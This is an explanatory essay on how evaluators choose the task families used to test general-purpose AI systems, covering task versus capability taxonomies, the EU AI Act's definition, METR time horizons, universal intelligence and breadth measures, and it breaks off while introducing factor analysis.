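# Choosing the task families on which a general-purpose AI system is evaluated

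## What it means to list the tasks of a general-purpose system

A general-purpose AI system is one that people can use for many kinds of work without rebuilding it. The large language models behind chat assistants are the familiar example. The same model can draft letters, correct program code, answer questions about a contract and, once a developer has connected it to a browser, fill in web forms. Evaluating such a system means giving it problems, scoring its responses and using the scores to predict how well it will do in real use. An evaluation can't include every problem a user might bring, so its designers have to choose which kinds to include. The scores are evidence about those kinds of problem and possibly about some others.

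Systems built for one job, such as spam filters and chess engines, rarely raise this difficulty. A spam filter sorts mail into two piles, and its developers test it on labelled mail that they kept out of the training data. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out that the target of such an evaluation is self-evident, because the developers trained the system towards a clear objective. The scope is limited, because the system will only receive one type of input. A second evaluator with the same inputs and the same metric can also reproduce the result.

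Developers train a language model largely to predict pieces of text, but people want it for other tasks. Evaluators therefore write questions to test broad properties such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, but Wang and colleagues call the link between those scores and performance on particular real-world tasks "often quite tenuous". Users also combine tasks freely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. A careful designer might have listed mathematics, and perhaps Latin verse, but probably not the combination.

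### From one booking to a taxonomy

A user might ask a travel-booking assistant for a return flight from Lisbon to Oslo on two given dates, for under 300 euros, with a hotel near the station. This request is a *task instance*, or one concrete problem. The *task* is the set of all requests that share an instruction (book a trip that meets the given conditions) and a scoring rule (the booking exists and meets every condition).

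Burden formally defines a task as a function *M* that takes parameters and returns exactly one instance, μ = *M*(x₁, …, xₙ). In Burden's running example, a maze, the parameters are the width, the height, the layout of the walls and the position of the goal. For the booking task, they would include the cities, the dates, the budget and the number of travellers. If two different bookings have identical parameters, the description of the task lacks a parameter. A system π earns a score *R*(π, μ) on each attempt at an instance. Because the same system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, its performance on that instance is the expected score, ψ(π, μ) = E[*R*(π, μ)].

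The distribution over a task's instances is separate from the task itself and sets how often each kind of instance appears in the test. Suppose the assistant completes 95% of simple return trips and 40% of trips through several cities. The same assistant would score 89.5% on a test with nine simple trips for every complicated one, and 67.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. Averages also hide odd patterns. Burden asks what one should make of the chess computer Deep Blue if it could beat a world champion and yet lose to an amateur. It isn't obvious whether such a machine would be "good at chess", even though chess is about as well defined as tasks get.

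A *task family* is a group of tasks that a designer treats as one kind, expecting performance on some of them to indicate performance on the rest. A family of web errands might include booking a trip, returning a purchase, renewing a library card and reserving a restaurant table. The designer's expectation may be wrong, since an assistant that books flights well may still get stuck on a return form that requires a photograph of the damaged goods. If such mismatches are common, the family is a poor one.

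An organised list of task families is a *taxonomy*. It usually has levels, so web errands might fall under a broader heading such as "acting on a computer". A taxonomy can also list capabilities, which are discussed below. To test a system on the listed families, evaluators write *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of task instances with a scoring procedure. Several benchmarks reported together form a *suite*. *Coverage* is how much of the intended range of tasks the suite samples. A suite whose only web errands are fifty flight bookings covers that family poorly, even if each booking is a good test item.

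Testing every variation of even a single task is infeasible. If trips differ in six respects and each respect has five settings, there are 15,625 combinations. With eight respects, there are 390,625. The number of samples needed for a fixed level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and Burden notes that this "curse of dimensionality" affects the evaluation of AI systems as well as their training. In practice, the designer groups the combinations into families, tests a few, and relies on the grouping to infer how the system would perform on the rest.

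*Granularity* is how coarsely or finely the taxonomy divides the range of tasks. "Web errands" is a coarse category, "booking a trip" is finer, and "changing the date of a flight already paid for" is finer still. No level of granularity is the correct one, but the choice affects how broad a system appears. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of software that looks very general if its makers describe its use as "social media", and much less general if they describe it as "next-token prediction".

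### What is to be done, and what doing it requires

The items listed so far are tasks, but a designer can instead list what those tasks require. Booking a trip through four cities takes planning, since the second flight depends on when the first one lands and the hotel depends on both. Planning is a *capability*, meaning something a system can do across all tasks with the same requirement. Evaluators can't observe planning directly, so they infer it from whether the bookings succeed or fail.

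Burden distinguishes performance-oriented from capability-oriented evaluation. A performance-oriented evaluator would report that the assistant completed 70% of the test bookings. A capability-oriented evaluator would try to describe the assistant itself, for instance by reporting that it reliably handles trips of up to four connected legs. If someone replaces the easy bookings in the test with hard ones, the 70% figure drops, but the four-leg limit should stay the same. This stability makes capabilities attractive, and Burden thinks safety work cannot do without them. Measuring them requires a theory of what makes an instance difficult, and evidence that the test measures planning rather than, say, familiarity with airline websites. Psychologists call the second requirement *construct validity*.

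Items on the two kinds of list do not correspond one to one. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the fact that one instance makes several demands at different levels. For example, a question may require little searching for relevant information but a lot of quantitative reasoning. The ratings in this table are only illustrative, but they show the pattern.

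| Task | Family | Planning | Reading comprehension | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a trip through four cities | Web errands | high | medium | medium |
| Renew a library card | Web errands | low | low | none |
| Draw up a month of hospital shifts | Office work | high | low | medium |
| Summarise a contract | Office work | low | high | low |

The two web errands have little in common except the browser, while the trip and the hospital shifts belong to different families but require the same capability. Sorting tasks by what is to be done will therefore group tasks that may differ greatly in difficulty for a system, and sorting them by the capability they require will group tasks that no customer would think of as similar. Mixing the two kinds of category in a single list ("coding, translation, reasoning, memory") also penalizes the same weakness twice, because a system that reasons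 badly will lose marks under both reasoning and coding.

If a list of tasks includes booking travel, someone deciding whether to let an assistant do it can use the result directly. A list of capabilities is shorter and might predict performance on tasks that nobody listed, but only as far as the inference from scores to capabilities is sound.

### "A wide range of distinct tasks"

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. This works for a system with a single purpose, such as a spam filter. The Act has a separate category, the general-purpose AI model, for models without a fixed purpose. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition, which amendments in 2026 left unchanged, does not list the tasks, specify how many make a range wide,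 or give a test for when two tasks are distinct.

Companies need to know whether they provide a general-purpose model, because providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission enforces these duties from August 2026, with fines if necessary, according to its *General FAQ*. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) cites a survey of European start-ups about an earlier draft of the definition. Of the respondents, 45% said that their systems were general-purpose, and another 13% could not tell.

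Uuk and colleagues work through four ways of reading "distinct tasks".

*Quantity* is the number of tasks a system can perform. Nicolas Moës proposed calling a system general-purpose if it could foreseeably carry out, say, ten or more tasks from an official EU list. No such list existed, so Uuk and colleagues look at substitutes. O\*NET, a database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and a coarser list of about 300 work activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. Ten of O\*NET's task statements could all come from one profession, while ten of its work activities would cover much of working life. The task statements even separate "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them. Any list also goes out of date as new products create new tasks, and a ten-task threshold gives developers who want to avoid the law a reason to limit their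 systems to nine.

*Performance* adds the condition that the system do the tasks well. This excludes cases such as a crude autocomplete program that could in principle write a complex report, but a very poor one. However, it requires a benchmark and a pass mark for every task, so it still requires a list of tasks. It also gives developers a motive to understate what their systems can do.

*Adaptability* is how easily a system takes on a task that is new to it, from an instruction or a few examples. For example, players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3, found prompts that let them use the game for quite different tasks, because it still had all of GPT-3's abilities. Defining generality as adaptability is attractive because it doesn't require a fixed list of tasks. But not every system without a fixed purpose learns this way, and an evaluator still has to choose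 some new tasks to try.

*Emergence* refers to abilities that appear as developers increase a model's size, data or computation, including abilities they did not know they had produced. It explains why a list of tasks drawn up beforehand will miss some abilities. It is a weak legal criterion because nobody can reliably identify these abilities in advance, and failing to observe any proves little.

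Uuk and colleagues would treat a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any one of the four readings. The first two readings require a list of tasks, while the other two are mostly reasons to distrust such a list.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call a precise list of capabilities and tasks "not feasible" and use a measure of size instead. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or produce images or video from text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of a model's parameters multiplied by the amount of its training data, and a developer can estimate it without testing the model. The guidelines include language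 because, in the Commission's view, no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities.

The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". In its April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, proposed a threshold ten times lower than the final one and judged benchmarks "still too immature" to serve as the criterion. The final guidelines leave open that benchmarks may play a part later. The compute test is at least quick to apply. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and 126 more that might be. Wang and colleagues object to compute thresholds in general because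 they miss harmful systems that need little compute and can catch harmless ones, such as climate models, that need a lot. The requirement that a model generate language or text-driven images excludes the climate models, but it does not help catch harmful systems that need little compute.

The exceptions also make it necessary to consider a model's tasks. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets the criterion, but the European Commission excludes it if transcribing is all it does competently. A model below the threshold can count if it is unusually general. Somebody still has to judge whether a set of tasks is narrow, and that depends on how finely the tasks are divided. The AI Office had offered a model trained only on code as a likely exception, since it could perform only "a narrow set of tasks (coding)". A programmer might count finding a bug, designing a database and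 translating a program into another language as at least three tasks. The final guidelines do not include the example of the code model.

ESM3, a family of models for predicting and designing proteins, is a harder case. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, put its training compute at about 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, and name five things it does: generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding sequences that fold into a given structure, annotating function, and designing proteins step by step. ESM3 fails the second half of the Commission's test because it does not work in human language, though a biologist may well see these as five distinct tasks. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, although they think it could ease several steps towards a biological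 weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead counts as general-purpose any AI that performs sufficiently distinct tasks within one domain, such as structural biology.

Another option would be to list capabilities instead of tasks. Burden and colleagues, writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, start from 14 cognitive abilities with roots in human psychology and keep four, while granting that a different selection may be defensible. Which models qualify as general-purpose depends heavily on the pass mark. Many small and older models qualify at 3.0 to 3.5 on their scale, while only the very best of those they examined, such as OpenAI's o1, qualify at 4.5. They add in a footnote that what counts as a task and what counts as a wide range of tasks are linked decisions. Requiring a few tasks that are each a whole domain can give the same result as requiring many that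 are each a specific problem type. On this view, Moës's figure of ten can't be interpreted without a definition of how large a task is.

### Four decisions

Anyone who lists the tasks of a general-purpose system makes four decisions, sometimes without noticing. The first is where the tasks come from. Travel booking may be listed because people do it for a living, because it appears in records of what users request, because an expert thought of it, because a failure could do harm, or because it draws on an ability that psychologists already know how to measure. The second is granularity, such as whether travel booking is listed separately or as part of web errands. The third is how much weight each task gets. A plain average over tasks is also a weighting, so if the list has ten errands and one exercise in reading contracts, the errands count ten times as much. The fourth is how to revise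 the list, including who adds the tasks that users invent next year, who removes the ones that every system now passes, and whether new scores can still be compared with old ones.

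## Dividing tasks by the form of interaction: prediction, control, dialogue and long-horizon planning

A designer can list tasks by looking only at how a system and its surroundings act on each other, without data about jobs, users or human psychology. Tasks with the same pattern of interaction belong to the same family. The usual way to describe these patterns comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward.

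### The loop between agent and environment

The system under test is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is the *environment*. At step *t* the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ, and the environment responds with a reward rₜ and the next observation oₜ₊₁. When a travel assistant books a flight, the observation is a web page, the action is a click or a line of typing, and the reward may stay at zero until the last step, when a script checks the booking and gives a 1 or a 0. Burden allows the reward to include several numbers, such as a performance metric and a safety metric, so the script could also check whether the assistant gave the traveller's passport number to the wrong site.

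Two probability rules describe the whole interaction between an agent and its environment. The agent's *policy* π gives the probability of each action after the history hₜ of everything so far. The environment's rule, P(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each observation and reward after that history and the action aₜ. Prediction, control, dialogue and long-horizon planning differ in the environment's rule.

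In *prediction*, the action has no effect on what the agent sees next, so P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) = P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ). For example, an assistant's estimate of whether a flight will leave late doesn't affect when it leaves. In *control*, the action affects the next observation, as when clicking "confirm" brings up a different page from clicking "back". In *dialogue*, the next observation comes from another participant, who has information the agent lacks and aims the agent may not share. A traveller may ask for "somewhere warm" without mentioning their budget. In *long-horizon planning*, the agent takes many actions before any reward shows whether they were right, and an early error can ruin the later steps.

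| Form | What the action affects | Travel example | Typical failure | Usual way of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | only the score | estimating a delay | a wrong or overconfident answer | comparison with a known answer |
| Control | the next observation | filling in a booking form | getting lost on an unfamiliar page | a check of the final state |
| Dialogue | what another person thinks and says | settling dates with a traveller | misjudging what the person wants | the outcome, plus a judgement of the conversation |
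| Long-horizon planning | events many steps later | arranging a conference for 200 people | an early error that surfaces late | completion of the whole project |

Evaluators test all these forms of interaction. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, included a prediction task in which models scored philosophical arguments, with no effect on the arguments themselves. The models fell short of human performance, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's report. OSWorld-Verified tests control by having a model operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of its tasks, slightly above the human figure of 72.4%. τ²-bench tests dialogue by having the model act as a customer-service agent. In the telecoms part, the customer also has to act, for example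 by changing a setting on the phone. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 99.3% of the telecoms cases and 91.9% of the retail ones. Another language model plays the customer, though, so these figures are weaker evidence of how models handle impatient or confused people. The best-known measure of long tasks is METR's time horizon, which had reached about a working week by November 2026.

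### One form inside another

Formally, these families overlap, because prediction, dialogue and long-horizon planning can all be defined as forms of control. Prediction is control in which the action has no effect on the next observation. Dialogue is control in an environment whose hidden state includes another person's beliefs and wishes. Long-horizon planning is control with a late reward, with no fixed threshold for how late it must be.

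Conversely, a designer can cast control and dialogue as sequence prediction. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) demonstrated this with Gato, a single network of about 1.2 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. The researchers converted words, image patches, button presses in Atari games and the joint movements of a robot arm into numbered tokens in a long sequence, and Gato learned to predict the next token in recordings, most of them of expert behaviour. In use, a program passed each predicted action to the game or robot and added the resulting observation to the sequence. With the same weights, Gato could caption pictures, chat and stack blocks, and it reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of the tasks.

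Even if one training method covers them all, one reason to list these forms of interaction separately is that the same accuracy has different consequences. If a system picks the wrong token or the wrong click 1% of the time, it makes half a mistake on average over 50 separate predictions. But if it takes 50 steps on a website and can never find its way back after its first wrong click, it spends about 11 of those steps off course on average. A test made only of fixed questions can't reveal this difference. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed more generally that the expected cost of imitating an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps, because each error may take the imitator into situations that the expert's recordings never covered.

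The forms also differ in what an evaluator needs to score them. For a prediction task, the same file of answers can score a thousand models. A control task needs a working environment instead, because each agent's choices determine what it sees next. Dialogue needs a partner who can respond to unscripted remarks. Long projects need a reliable check at the end, and each attempt takes so long that the evaluator can run only a few. A suite that averages all the forms into one score will tend to fill up with prediction items, because they take the least work to run.

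DeepMind's *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), or bsuite, by Osband and colleagues, extends the argument from different failures by dividing control itself according to what makes an agent fail. Its 23 experiments target a handful of issues, including memory, exploration, noise and credit assignment (working out which earlier action earned a later reward). Each experiment is small and has adjustable difficulty. In "deep sea", an agent descends through a grid of *N* rows and finds the prize only if it moves right in every row. An agent that moves at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about once in a million attempts when *N* is 20, while one that explores systematically needs far fewer attempts. In another experiment, the agent sees a cue at the start and must recall it *N* steps later, so only a failure of memory can explain a wrong answer.

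When an agent fails bsuite's "deep sea" task, its developers know fairly well what to repair. A failed flight booking is much less informative, since the cause may be the agent's reading, its planning or a slow page. But customers have no use for an agent that walks through a grid, and a good score on "deep sea" doesn't show whether the same agent would search sensibly for a cheaper fare. bsuite also has no dialogue tasks, and it would be hard to build a small dialogue environment with a single adjustable setting.

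### How errors add up over many steps

Long tasks look like a separate family mainly because the chance of failure grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, and can't repair errors, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. A difference of less than one percentage point per step, which is hardly visible in a test of single steps, therefore decides whether the agent is useful for the whole task.

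An agent's ability to recover from errors affects its chance of success as much as its reliability does. If it notices and repairs half of its errors before they do harm, the chance of a fatal error per step drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance of success rises to about 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. The true gain is a little smaller because repairs take extra steps. Whether an error can be repaired also depends on the environment. An assistant can correct a wrong date on a form, but it may not be able to undo a non-refundable purchase. Two tasks of equal length can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, depending on how many of their steps are irreversible.

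Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results fit the model without recovery surprisingly well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Doubling a task's length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The model also predicts that the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considers the difference within the noise. For 99% reliability, the predicted ratio is about 1/70. If that held for an agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

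People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than the constant-failure-rate model predicts. In the same data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model then implies about 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation is that the human curve pools people of different skill, and a mixture of fast and slow decays always looks slower than a single one.

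Later data suggest that tasks are mixed in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task. If the time a task takes humans alone set the AI's odds of success, and attempts were independent, the attempts should all succeed or all fail for about 60% of the pairs of AI and task. The observed figure was 83%. So an agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length nearly always completes some of them and nearly always fails others, for reasons unrelated to length.

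### Human time as a continuous scale

"Long-horizon" is an awkward name for a task family because there is no clear length at which a task becomes long-horizon. METR ranks every task by how long it takes a human to complete, so it needs no cutoff. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is applied in practice.

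METR first collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It then pays skilled professionals to do them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, which METR had enlarged in January 2026, no valid timings existed and an expert's value took their place. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to the agent's successes:

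log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the human time, *p* is the agent's probability of success, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The number α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% *time horizon* is the length at which *p* = ½. The odds are then even and their logarithm is zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β).

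The table compares this curve with Ord's for an invented agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 0.6.

| Human time | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |

Both curves give this agent the same horizon but differ at nearly every other point, so someone deciding whether to hand over an eight-hour job would reach very different conclusions depending on the curve. A horizon therefore describes only one point on the curve. METR does not publish horizons for 99% reliability because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

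The number reflects how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. The human times come from people who, like the agent, are new to the project, and an employee who knew the code would often be quicker. In terms of the loop, METR measures the length of a chain of actions that depend on each other. Repairing a complex system counts as one long task when each fix exposes the next fault. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel.

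A scale of task length has a clear advantage over a task family because it can show progress without the category being redefined every year. But it works only where the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from 26 AIs, using a model that allowed a nonlinear relation between time and difficulty. Over the whole range, time was a good predictor. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, the curve was nearly flat, so tasks of those lengths were about equally hard. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on video understanding, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated, and a 2026 study that found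 the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the uncertainty about human times back into the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

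### Longer tasks and slower feedback

By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range that METR could measure reliably. METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, few of which were that long. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks with much longer estimated human times and open-ended tasks that a script can't score.

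Growth continued on the tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. At their rate, task length grows about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with about 10-fold at the new rate. The new values assume that the old line extends to week-long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that there is no prior reason to expect this, since the line could have another flat or steep stretch beyond the lengths tested so far.

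By contrast, models did worse than people on both open-ended tasks. One was the philosophical arguments described earlier. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful, although some newer models, such as Opus 5.5, had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

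These results suggest that length is only one of the ways in which tasks differ. Scoring an argument is presumably a much shorter job than a week of programming, yet models do the programming better. The tasks also differ in how success is checked. A program can test code in seconds, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. For a philosophical judgement or the design of an experiment, the reward is another person's opinion, which is slow, expensive and open to dispute. Epoch AI found a similar division when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. The three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to verify.

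Two tests can't establish a second scale, and philosophy and programming differ in more than feedback. A comparison within one domain is better evidence. METR had earlier scored agents' software work both with automatic tests and as a whole, and reports that performance dropped substantially under the second method. Part of that drop reflects a stricter standard, since code can pass every test and still be too untidy to use, but most paid work has to meet that standard. A list that sorts tasks by length alone would not separate work that only has to pass tests from work that is judged as a whole. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so this second scale may lack a unit like the human hour for some time.

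### Weighting every possible environment

All these schemes still leave the designer to pick the tasks. One proposal avoids the choice by including everything. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined intelligence in words as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The phrase is close to the AI Act's "wide range of distinct tasks", but Legg and Hutter turned it into a formula:

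Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(*e*)) · V(π, *e*), summed over all *e* in *E*

Υ (upsilon) is the score of the agent π. *E* is the set of all computable environments, those a computer program could simulate, whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, *e*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *e*. K(*e*) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(*e*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. This weighting keeps the infinite sum finite and builds a preference for simple explanations into the measure.

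The formula has advantages that no finite suite has. It doesn't require dividing tasks into families, because its sum already includes any prediction problem, game or conversation that a computer can simulate, whatever its length. No small group of complex tasks carries much weight, so an agent can't do well by preparing for particular tasks and has to learn from experience in environments it has never seen. The weights also follow from a stated principle rather than a committee's preferences.

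The practical objection is that nobody can calculate the score. No program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, because it would have to determine which shorter programs run for ever, and Turing proved that no program can do this in general. Legg and Joel Veness (2011) approximated the score by generating short random programs, using them as environments and averaging the agents' rewards. Their procedure ranks simple learning agents, but the result depends on the programming language used for the random programs.

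This dependence is part of the definition. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so K(*e*) requires a *reference machine*. Changing the machine alters K by at most a constant number of bits, which matters little when comparing the complexity of very long objects. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so if a new machine shortens the program for one environment by 20 bits, the weight of that environment rises about a millionfold. One could even define a machine on which the program for the travel-booking site is one bit long, and booking travel would then make up half the test. The choice of machine therefore determines the distribution of tasks, though less visibly than choosing the tasks directly. Jan Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective", since a suitable choice of machine can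 push an agent's score close to the top or the bottom of the range.

A natural choice of machine would still give weights unlike those users would choose. A world that repeats 0, 1, 0, 1 has a very short program, while a website with real airports, current fares and a refund policy needs one so long that its weight is practically zero. An agent could therefore fail every task people bring to an assistant with almost no effect on its total score.

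Weighting all possible problems equally would be worse, because every system would then have the same average score. This result is called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it for optimisation in 1997, after Wolpert had given a version for learning. For example, a predictor might see the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, two start with each pair of bits, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so every rule for guessing is right on exactly four. The same cancellation happens with longer sequences, and with search problems when algorithms don't repeat a guess.

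The theorem averages evenly over all problems, nearly all of which are pure noise. The actual world has regularities that a system can learn, so the theorem is no argument against general-purpose systems in practice. It does mean that any ranking of systems depends partly on how the problems are weighted. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving more weight to simple environments, which is already a decision about which tasks matter.

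### Generality, stability and realism

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring breadth of performance directly instead of measuring intelligence. They start with a probability distribution *Q* over a set of tasks, and write f(M, t) for the performance of model M on task t, from 0 to 1. They then separate three assumptions that evaluators often make together.

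*Generality* is the assumption that a system should do well across the whole environment of tasks, and its measure is the mean of f(M, t) over tasks drawn from *Q*. *Stability* is the assumption that a fixed subset *S* of tasks stays representative, so the evaluator combines the scores on *S* by a fixed rule. *Realism* is the assumption that performance comes from a hidden property of the model, I(M), which a separate function gₜ turns into performance on each task. Someone who calls a model "more intelligent" because it solves abstract puzzles relies on realism. Dhar and colleagues hold that evaluation needs only generality. To support this, they show that models rank differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

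The separation is useful because it lets a designer care about breadth without believing in one underlying intelligence or treating this year's benchmarks as permanent. But it may not remove the need to choose tasks, because the definition includes *Q*. Suppose one model completes 90% of web errands and 50% of contract summaries, and another completes 60% and 70%. If four in five tasks are errands, the first model scores higher, 82% to 62%. If four in five are contract summaries, the second scores higher, 68% to 58%.

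Because a mean hides too much, Dhar and colleagues add a measure based on difficulty. They plot the model's average success ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h, then compute how widely its successes are spread along that curve, s² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, where h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. Their index of generality is Γ = 1/s. A model that does all the easy tasks and fails the harder ones has a smaller spread, and so a higher index, than one whose successes are scattered. They argue that this makes scores stable when the distribution of tasks shifts.

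The index works as intended when two models have the same total success, measured as the area under the curve. A model that completes everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has an index of 0.43, while one that completes half of everything up to difficulty 8 has an index of 0.22. But a third model that completes everything up to difficulty 8 gets only 0.15. It can do everything the other two can and more, yet it ranks last because successes on hard tasks widen the spread. The index can therefore only be used alongside a separate measure of how much a model can do.

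The curve also depends on *Q*, because several kinds of task can share a level of difficulty. If a model does much better on two-hour coding jobs than on two-hour contract reviews, its value on the curve at two hours depends on the mix of the two. The mix stops mattering only if difficulty alone determines success. That is close to the realist's claim that one hidden ability lies behind all performance, which Dhar and colleagues reject. The evaluator also has to choose the scale of difficulty. Using the logarithm of hours, as METR does, instead of hours changes the spreads of different models by different amounts, and so can change the models' order.

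Dhar and colleagues also extend a result from learning theory to argue that testing on *n* tasks instead of one tightens the guarantee about unseen tasks by a factor of roughly √*n*. With 100 tasks, the margin of error shrinks about tenfold. The guarantee covers new tasks only if they come from the same *Q* as the old ones, so it doesn't cover uses that the designers left out.

In one thought experiment, three engineers build robots for sport. The first assumes stability and trains a robot for handball and badminton, but it fails at polo. The second assumes realism and looks for a general athletic ability, but finds that no single setting suits the conflicting demands of the three games. The third pursues generality and succeeds at all three, because the set of tasks used for optimisation, *Q*, already included polo.

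## Lists taken from the psychology of human abilities

People can play handball and polo, book flights and draw up hospital rotas, so a designer can test a general-purpose system on the abilities people use for these tasks. Psychologists have measured human abilities for more than a century, and several groups have recently turned their results into lists of capabilities to test in AI systems. A designer using such a list would test a travel assistant separately on planning, memory and reading.

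### How psychologists arrived at the abilities

The most widely used classification of human abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on *factor analysis*, a statistical method used to look for a few hidden variables that could explain why people's scores on many tests are correlated.

Suppose several hundred people take a set of tests. In the simplest version of the method, a person's score on test *i*, in standard units, is

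xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ

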